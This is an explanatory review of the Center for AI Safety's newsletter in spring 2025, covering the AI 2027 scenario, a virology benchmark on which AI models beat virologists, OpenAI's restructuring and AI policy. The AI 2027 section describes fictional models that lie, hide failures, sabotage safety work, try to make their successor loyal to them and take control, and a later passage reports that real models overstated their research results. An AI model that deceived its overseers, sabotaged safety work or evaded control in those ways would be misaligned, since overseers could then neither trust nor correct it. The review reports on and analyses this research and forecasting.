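# The AI Safety Newsletter in spring 2025: AI 2027, a virology test and the fight over state AI laws

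## The newsletter and what it printed from April to July 2025

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free digest of news about artificial intelligence and its dangers, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Between mid-April and early July 2025, CAIS sent out eight issues, numbers 51 to 58. Most of the stories were routine news about product launches, court rulings and export rules, but three mattered for much longer. One was AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and within a few years reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Another was a test of practical laboratory problems on which AI models beat expert virologists. The third was an attempt in Congress to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

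### CAIS and its newsletter

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. *AISN #45* (2024), its review of the year, divided its work into research, field-building and advocacy. The research included several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. Field-building included a computing cluster that has supported around 350 researchers, a textbook and an online course. For advocacy, CAIS had launched a sister organization, the CAIS Action Fund, which among other things pressed Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute. The review lists the newsletter under field-building, though some of its content could also count as advocacy.

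The first issue appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 April 2023, according to the forum's listing of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023). ChatGPT was a little over four months old, and the opening story of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* was about the new public attention to AI. It cited a YouGov poll in which 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and a 2022 survey in which 48% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Two other stories covered ChatGPT's new plugins and the jobs that language models might affect. In the greeting, CAIS promised news of AI and AI safety with "no technical background required", and it has kept those words since.

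The newsletter came out weekly in the spring and summer of 2023, about every two weeks that autumn, and roughly once a month by early 2024. By CAIS's own count, its subscribers tripled during 2024, to more than 24,000 at the end of the year. They read it on Substack or listen to a narrated version on Spotify and Apple Podcasts. CAIS also posts copies on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who work on AI risk. The newsletter has no advertisements or paywall, and donors cover its cost, according to the page *CAIS Publications*.

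The researcher Corin Katzke wrote the *AI Safety Newsletter* of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in spring 2025, and its feed lists issues 55 to 58 under his name. Laura Hiscott now writes it with Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, and CAIS itself is listed as a third author. Alice Blair joined them for two issues in the summer of 2026. The archive shows an issue every second Tuesday since 21 July 2026. Issue 86, of 24 November, led with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as it went public.

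### How an issue is built

An issue normally has two main stories of a few hundred words each. Within each story, bold sentences make claims that the text below them explains or supports. A reader can follow the argument from the bold sentences alone, but will miss the qualifications. In issue 55, for instance, the newsletter states in bold that the Trump administration wants to capture the world market for AI chips, and the paragraph below gives one piece of evidence, forthcoming guidance against using Chinese chips. The main stories are followed by a list of short items, usually a sentence each, under headings such as Government, Industry and Civil Society.

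The newsletter uses a few technical terms without much explanation, despite the promise on its masthead. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Dual-use knowledge or technology is useful both for beneficial work and for causing serious harm.

| Issue | Date (2025) | Main stories |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 15 April | Launch of AI Frontiers; the AI 2027 scenario |
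| 52 | 22 April | AI models and the virology test; AI-enabled coups |
| 53 | late April | Open letter against OpenAI's restructuring; prizes for safety benchmarks |
| 54 | mid-May | OpenAI's revised plan; a research agenda from Singapore |
| 55 | 20 May | End of the chip diffusion rule and chip sales to the Gulf; three proposals in Congress, one of them the ban on state AI laws |
| 56 | 28 May | Google's video model Veo 3; Claude Opus 4 and voluntary safety commitments |
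| 57 | 17 June | New York's RAISE Act, the only main story |
| 58 | 3 July | The Senate removes the ban on state AI laws; two court rulings on AI and copyright |

### The other stories of the spring

The lead story of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #51* (2025) was about AI Frontiers, a magazine of expert commentary that CAIS had launched the week before. Among the first articles was one by Katzke and Gideon Futerman against a race to superintelligence. They argued that a superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would act without human operators, and that the winner of the race might lose control of something more powerful than a national military. Jason Hausenloy, a staff writer, opposed selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China because they would help it run AI models at scale, though they would help less with developing better ones. The magazine also prints people who disagree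 with CAIS, which favours a form of deterrence. In July the newsletter pointed readers to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who argue that a nuclear framework for AI inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-by-sector rules. Every issue from 52 to 58 listed articles from AI Frontiers, so the news section also publicised the magazine.

The second story of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #52* summarised a report on AI-enabled coups by researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit. Seizing a state by force today requires willing soldiers. Autonomous military systems would remove that need, and with it a check on would-be dictators. The researchers identified three things that would raise the danger: AI systems openly loyal to a particular leader, systems with secret loyalties that nobody detects in time, and exclusive access to the strongest models for a handful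 of people. They also described a slower, non-military route, in which a government replaces its officials with loyal AI systems and uses targeted propaganda to weaken democracy. Their proposed remedies included oversight bodies, clear legal limits, and command structures in which critical actions need the consent of several people. CAIS worried that fear of someone else's coup might tempt well-meaning people to strike first, but saw hope in the fact that nobody yet knows who will hold such power, which gives everyone a reason to rule it out now.

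OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took up half of each of the next two issues. It began as a charity whose purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI the company means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A nonprofit board controlled the business and capped what investors could earn from it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public-benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against returns to shareholders, and to have the nonprofit sell its control. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this. It pointed out that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission, and said the officials had to decide whether the change served the charitable purpose or threatened it. Goldman (2025),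 in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than thirty signatories, nine of them former employees. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* sets out the letter's argument at length, safeguard by safeguard, but omits OpenAI's case for the change.

On 5 May OpenAI partly gave way and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. CAIS objected in *AI Safety Newsletter #54* that the new company would issue ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and that a right to appoint directors is weaker than direct oversight of what the company develops and releases. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* lent the second objection some support. It reported on a document OpenAI had sent the attorney general, under which the nonprofit's board could dismiss directors, but the nonprofit would get shares and only access to the new company's technology.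 This suggests that the nonprofit would no longer own or control that technology. In August more than a hundred people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Lawrence Lessig, signed another letter asking the company to be transparent about its plans, according to Encode (2025), an advocacy group. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued over the abandonment of its charitable mission. He lost, according to a headline in the *AI Safety Newsletter* of spring 2026.

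The newsletter also covered a meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries had gathered to agree on priorities for safety research. Every government AI safety institute took part, including those of the United States and China. The resulting 40-page document recommends defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one is not disastrous. It sorts research into measuring risks, building safety into models during development, and monitoring and shutting down systems already in use. The document is based on the hope that even competitors gain from sharing such work. CAIS approved of the effort but acknowledged that it made no new technical contribution and did not address geopolitical conflict.

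In mid-May the Department of Commerce withdrew the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, days before it was due to take effect. This Biden administration rule would have sorted countries into three tiers, with different restrictions on buying American AI chips and models. The separate ban on selling advanced chips to China stayed in place. President Trump then announced deals in the Gulf. Katzke reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) that the United Arab Emirates could receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati firm G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. Saudi Arabia's new state AI company, Humain, was to start with 18,000. In Katzke's account, the case for the deals was that they would draw in Gulf money that might otherwise have gone to China and let American companies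 get round the limits of the US power grid. Some US officials feared that the deals would erode the country's lead in computing capacity. Since the terms were unclear, Katzke declined to say which effect was larger. The same issue covered a bill that would require chips under export control to report their location, because smugglers may have moved 100,000 of them into China in 2024. American policy on China itself loosened later in the year. Nvidia's H200 chips were going to China in December, according to the headline of issue 67 in the podcast edition of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

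The second half of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* covered the copyright rulings. In two cases decided within days of each other, federal judges in California sided with the company on whether it may train a language model on copyrighted books without permission. William Alsup, in the case against Anthropic, held that a flood of competing machine-written books is no more a legal injury to authors than competition from schoolchildren who have learned to write well, but he sent Anthropic's use of pirated copies to trial. Vince Chhabria, in the case against Meta, thought the comparison absurd given how much a machine can write, and sided with Meta only because the plaintiffs had brought no evidence of harm to their sales.

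### Where reporting turns into advocacy

The plainest example is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025). Katzke reported that Anthropic had loosened some of its own safety and security commitments before it released Claude Opus 4, and concluded in bold, "Voluntary governance is fragile." He added that this held whether or not the changes were justified. That is a fair argument about promises in general, since a company that writes its own rules can rewrite them under competitive pressure. But it leaves open whether these particular changes made the release less safe and whether a law would have worked better.

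Issue 52 has a subtler case. A sentence in bold follows the virology results: "Publicly available AI systems should not have highly dual-use virology capabilities." A skimmer would take this for a finding, because only the next line attributes the view to the study's researchers, who came mainly from CAIS and a partner organisation, SecureBio.

The short news items are even looser. Issue 53 describes a Gladstone AI report in favour of a national superintelligence project in one sentence, then adds in brackets, "We still think that's a bad idea." Readers can at least tell whose opinion that is. CAIS was less careful in issue 51, in an item about a California bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Legislators had turned the bill into one about aircraft liens, and CAIS called the amendment suspicious without offering any evidence of what lay behind it.

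CAIS had a stake in each of the three main stories. It was promoting its own strategy for superintelligence when it reviewed AI 2027, its researchers had helped build the virology test, and its Action Fund had co-sponsored a California AI safety bill of the kind the federal ban was meant to stop.

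## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario and the dispute over its forecast

*AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story about an American company that hands its research over to AI and has a superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project to produce it. He wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the policy advocate Thomas Larsen and the Harvard student Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text in a livelier style. Kokotajlo had published a shorter scenario in August 2021, in which he foresaw models reasoning step by step in writing, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

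The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They called the result their best guess, but 2027 was only their single most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that when they started writing, the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the outcome as likely as not. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander advised readers to think of the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

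### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

The company, OpenBrain, is fictional, and so is its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1 for AI research, using about 200 times the computation that went into GPT-4. Agent-1 codes quickly and knows more facts than any human, but it fails at simple tasks that take a long time. Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It is nearly as good as the best human research engineers, but three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists still have better "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 because it might be able to hack its way out of the company and survive elsewhere. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

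Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help OpenBrain find two new techniques, which lead to Agent-3 in March. One lets a model reason in long strings of numbers instead of written English. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". It can carry over 1,000 times more information, but people can no longer read the model's reasoning. With the other technique, OpenBrain repeatedly has the model solve problems using a lot of computation, then trains it to reach the same answers quickly. Agent-3 codes better than any human, but it also flatters users and covers up its failures. Training makes the known lies rarer, but the safety team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

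In September, Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human. Its training has rewarded success far more than honesty, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an obstacle. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. The evidence against it is circumstantial. For instance, its work on some safety tasks improves when random noise disturbs its thinking, which suggests it had been sabotaging them. In October, a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about Agent-4. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to stop using it while DeepCent is two months behind.

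The story splits here into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and the AIs take control and eventually kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read and builds a safer superintelligence, and a small group ends up with enormous power. The authors wrote the race ending first because they found it the most plausible. They prefer the decision to slow down but do not recommend the rest of that ending as a plan.

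### What the research speed-up means

The scenario depends on an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Dividing a year by this multiplier gives the time AI-assisted research takes to make a year's worth of unassisted progress.

| Date in the story | Model | Research speed-up | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 8 months |
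| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | about 5 weeks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | about 1 week |

AI 2027 applies the speed-up only to better algorithms, which it treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate. A tenfold research speed-up therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

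Each copy of Agent-4 thinks about 50 times as fast as a human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, so together they do as much thinking as 15 million researchers at human speed. Research still goes only 50 times faster, because the copies have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. It is a coincidence that this figure matches the thinking speed of each copy. The same thing happens with Agent-3, whose copies amount to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed but only quadruple the pace of research.

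### The forecast behind the dates

Everything after March 2027 depends on when Agent-3 arrives. A separate document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), gives the case for that date, with additional estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. It forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder". A company meets this definition if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

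Their simpler method extends a trend in AI models' time horizons found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's estimate was six weeks. Their median estimate for the horizon's doubling time was 4.5 months.

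Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes a little over 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take about six years, until 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The intuition is that someone who can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one.

The effect of that assumption is easiest to see with a first doubling of 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months, the next 3.24, and the total approaches a limit:

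4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so a model would pass any time horizon within that time. With the forecast's own initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. The 16 doublings then take about 37 months instead of 73 and end in spring 2028. This doesn't account for AI speeding up the research.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores and projected that AI would match the best humans on it during 2026. They then listed what such a model would still lack for real work at an AI company, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

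| Gap (median estimate in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to frontier AI work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
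| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to roughly 42, 33 and 75 months, though a sum of medians only approximates the median of the total. The model shortens these totals because AI helps with research along the way, giving medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, the forecasters settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033, all later than the date in the scenario.

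### CAIS's summary and the case for deterrence

In issue 51, the Center for AI Safety summarized the scenario stage by stage and recommended reading it in full. The dates and speed-ups in the summary match the original, but the Center left out the authors' later medians. It wrote that humans "eventually lose control" in the race ending, without mentioning the deaths. It also linked neuralese to Agent-4, although Agent-3 already uses it.

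CAIS identified three risk factors. The first is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well under testing while pursuing other goals. The second is racing, since DeepCent is close enough behind to make every pause look like surrender. The third is concentrated power, since a few executives and officials make the decisions in secret.

The one disagreement CAIS stated was that deterrence could play a larger role in a race to superintelligence. It did not say where this would have changed the plot. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had set out the idea a month earlier in "Superintelligence Strategy", written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that a state which sees a rival nearing superintelligence has a strong incentive to sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Because each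 state knows this about the others, none can expect to win by racing. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The main objection is that a state would have to recognise the danger in time. Unlike a missile launch, a breakthrough in training methods inside a data centre is not visible, and nobody has agreed at what point an attack would be justified. A state could wait too long, or start a war over a false alarm. AI 2027 describes a version of this problem. After the theft of Agent-2, the United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, which has already cut off and hardened much of its computing power, and the attacks do little damage. This outcome is only a guess, but supporters of deterrence need to address it.

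### The critics and the replies

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic who had gone through the forecast's code published a long attack on the forecast. The central complaint was that the result depended mostly on the assumed curve. If each doubling in task length takes less time than the one before, the starting point hardly matters. If the best model of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks, it would have needed six more doublings. Those would take over two years at a steady pace, but they add less than four months when the doubling time keeps shrinking.

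Lifland had already accepted part of this in May, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. He made shrinking doublings more probable at long time horizons and less probable at short ones, and added that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lower the probability of shrinking doublings. Together with a better treatment of diminishing returns and some smaller changes, this moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the method of adding up gaps. In reply to the June critique, the team conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not show a typical run of the model, and dropped one of their arguments for shrinking doublings. In December they disclosed a bug in the code, which gave a research speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87 at the halfway point between 1.1 and 8.5. The error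 had moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

The gaps drew an objection of their own. People are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, a critic argued in *Comments on AI 2027*, so closing the known gaps tends to reveal new ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously remote from real work, though it granted that people had once expected any machine that mastered chess to be generally intelligent. The table's allowance for "anything overlooked" is meant to cover this, but it is the least grounded number there. I would not say the criticisms refute the scenario, because

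 the authors never relied on the models alone. They do show how much of the date was judgement, as the authors acknowledged in a disclaimer that December.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a more basic objection in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work, establish that a system is safe and learn from using it. Better models do little to speed this up. The AI Futures Project answers that the loop in its scenario runs inside one company, whose researchers both make and use the AI, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not hold it back.

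AI research may also have slow steps of its own, most obviously waiting for experiments. If researchers and chips are complements, like cooks and ovens, then a million extra AI researchers with the same number of chips will mostly be waiting to use them. AI 2027 counts this waiting in its speed-up, which is why 15 million researchers' worth of thinking gives a factor of only 50. It also predicts that better researchers will learn more from each experiment. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI consider the data on both sides weaker than most people realise, and want experiments to settle the matter. The AI Futures Project has since partly conceded the point. Its *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the original model in December 2025, puts full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before then.

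### The dates move later, then earlier

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the two medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because time horizons were doubling faster than both men had thought and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them.

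Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averages the categories of prediction, and averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a software-repair benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They counted the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as a miss because they had seen no sign of Beijing merging its AI companies' research.

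In July the AI Futures Project had published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". This one recommends a course of action, in which the American and Chinese governments work together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow development until the world is ready.

### The scenario's late 2026 and the real one

The scenario forecasts a research speed-up of 1.9 and a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The revenue forecast looks good. Benjamin Todd, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $100 billion by July, so the larger of them had at least $50 billion. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI, superforecasters and the public most of all.

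The best evidence on the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

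Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's numbers imply AI is making overall AI progress 1.7 times faster, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's higher figure, 1.9, applies to algorithms alone and would make overall progress only about 1.45 times faster. Their own model had given the pace implied by METR's numbers a less than 4% chance. They all now expect an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They named METR's report as the biggest reason, so the report's uncertainty carries over to the new date.

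Results are less dramatic when AI works on its own. For "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed them rejected the results.

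These failures are consistent with the scenario's timeline, in which AI is still poor at choosing research directions at the end of 2026. They matter for the scenario's later events because Agent-4 cannot exist without that skill. The evidence about this skill conflicts, however. In preliminary results that Lifland and colleagues cited in August, Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

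## April 2025: the test on which AI models beat virologists

A week after reviewing AI 2027, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) led issue 52 with the results of a practical virology test. Researchers from CAIS and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, had given the test to virologists and to AI models that anyone could already use. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best of the models, scored 43.8%. CAIS took this as a sign that AI had overtaken human experts in practical knowledge of virology.

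### Writing and scoring the questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, most about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question describes an experiment and asks what the problem is or what to do next, and 221 include an image. The test is meant to cover know-how that virologists pick up from colleagues and seldom write down.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test's organisers recruited virologists with nearly six years of research experience on average, many of them at a conference, and 68 submitted more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The organisers then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. In AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and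 Laura Hiscott credit 57 virologists instead of 68, perhaps because some contributors had no questions left after the review. The test covers standard methods that laboratories routinely use for beneficial research, and SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it thought too hazardous.

Each question comes with four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only for selecting exactly the right set. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026).

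This strict scoring explains why everyone's marks look so low. Suppose that a question has five statements and that someone judges each of them correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then p⁵:

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22 and 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

So a virologist who scores 22.1% judges roughly 74% of the statements correctly, and o3 about 85%. Tossing a coin for each statement would give a score of 3%. The conversion is rough, since the number of statements varies and one misunderstanding can lead to several wrong answers. But it does show that someone can score 22.1% and still know a good deal of virology.

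### The fair comparison

The two headline scores come from different sets of questions. The 43.8% is o3's score on the whole test, whereas each virologist answered only a selection from the fields they had said they were expert in. If those selections were harder than the rest, the gap would exaggerate o3's advantage. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own selection, and o3 did better than 94% of them. This comparison is fairer because both sides face the same questions, and if anything it favours the virologists, who chose their own fields. Hendrycks and Hiscott give nearly the same figure, putting o3 in the 95th percentile.

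Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81% of the virologists. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google had released it in February 2024, fourteen months before the comparison appeared.

SecureBio's explanation for the experts' poor scores in their own fields is that the correct answers represent what a few virologists agreed on after review, and a single expert often departs from that consensus. A model trained on the writings of the whole field is better at reproducing it. In a real laboratory, a virologist whose experiment failed would ask colleagues, which the test did not allow. The result therefore shows that o3 is better than one virologist working alone, but not how it compares with a group. The models also consistently disagreed with the official answer on a few questions,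 and SecureBio began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

### CAIS's advice, and the claim about xAI

The researchers wanted AI companies to offer highly dual-use virology skills only to vetted scientists. In the system Hendrycks and Hiscott described, a model would by default refuse detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but the company would remove the filters for researchers who could show that their work was beneficial. SecureBio's own proposal was narrower, focusing on the methods most useful for causing mass harm.

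In issue 52, CAIS also told its readers that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had added safeguards because of the paper. The evidence for this is thin. Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that xAI had acknowledged the paper in a February document about risk management, but the company wrote only that it would "potentially utilize" measures such as training its model Grok to refuse harmful requests. Neither CAIS nor Chow described a safeguard already in place, though xAI may have added one by April. In June, Ho and Berg (2025) wrote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that they could find no public information on whether xAI had tested its models for biological risks.

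OpenAI told Chow that it had released o3 and o4-mini with new biological safeguards, which had caught 98.7% of the unsafe conversations in a thousand hours of testing. Anthropic had published its models' results on the test without proposing specific measures, and Google declined to comment. Of the four companies, CAIS mentioned only xAI.

The choice is awkward because Hendrycks was an adviser to xAI. He took the role in 2023 and still held it when the issue came out. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference dated four days later, lists him as the company's safety adviser, with a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. Issue 52 does not mention the role, although it was public and CAIS's website links to a news report about it, Peters and Roth's *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* (2023).

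Hendrycks had other ties to the industry. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that he was also advising Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, for $12 a year and again without equity. Earlier in 2024, while he was helping to draft a California AI safety bill, critics objected to his investment in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models. They argued that the bill would create demand for such tools. Hendrycks promised to divest and stay on as an unpaid adviser. These ties don't suggest that he had a financial reason to praise xAI, but an adviser has an interest in a company's reputation, and a sentence disclosing his role would have let readers judge the claim for themselves.

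### Claude Opus 4 and the meaning of "cannot rule out"

The virology results came up again in issue 56, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety presented the protections as a response to the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had been more guarded, calling the step "precautionary and provisional" and explaining that it could no longer clearly rule out such risks.

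Ho and Berg, of Epoch AI, thought Anthropic was largely justified, but they did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon. These judgements are compatible because a high score on a test such as VCT is hard to interpret, even though a low one is reassuring. They considered VCT more informative than other common biology benchmarks, but were sceptical that any set of written questions could show whether AI gives real help.

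### From a score to a danger

Hendrycks and Hiscott had few such doubts. A few hundred virologists from top programmes have the relevant skills, they argued, and so far those virologists have not wanted to start a pandemic. If hundreds of millions of people gain the same skills through AI, the probability that one of them will release a pathogen rises by orders of magnitude. "We have now demonstrated that LLMs amplify biorisk," they wrote, referring to large language models. SecureBio, describing the same test, said that it does not measure how hazardous a model is, and that later studies would have to examine whether AI helps people to do better experiments.

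Whether a high VCT score signals danger depends on what an untrained person can do with a good answer. Experts wrote the questions in technical language about problems that arise only once an experiment is well under way, and a beginner might never get that far. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the AI models themselves can get a beginner as far as those problems, and that expert advice matters most from then on.

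Ho and Berg gave two other reasons for doubt. Some laboratory skills are manual and come only with practice, and making a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They found neither reason decisive, because expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory. Better evidence would have to come from watching novices do laboratory work.

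### Novices with AI, on paper and in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, gave written biology tasks to novices from fields such as English and philosophy, who sometimes had AI models and sometimes only the internet. On VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. In the five-statement example, 5.1% corresponds to judging 55% of statements correctly, barely better than guessing.

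Across all eight benchmarks in the study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. The researchers report this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The VCT result rests on only ten people, though each answered many questions, and some participants already had experience of testing AI models. AI gave no advantage in one task where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. On many tasks the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not making full use of them. Almost 90% of those with AI gave no indication that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

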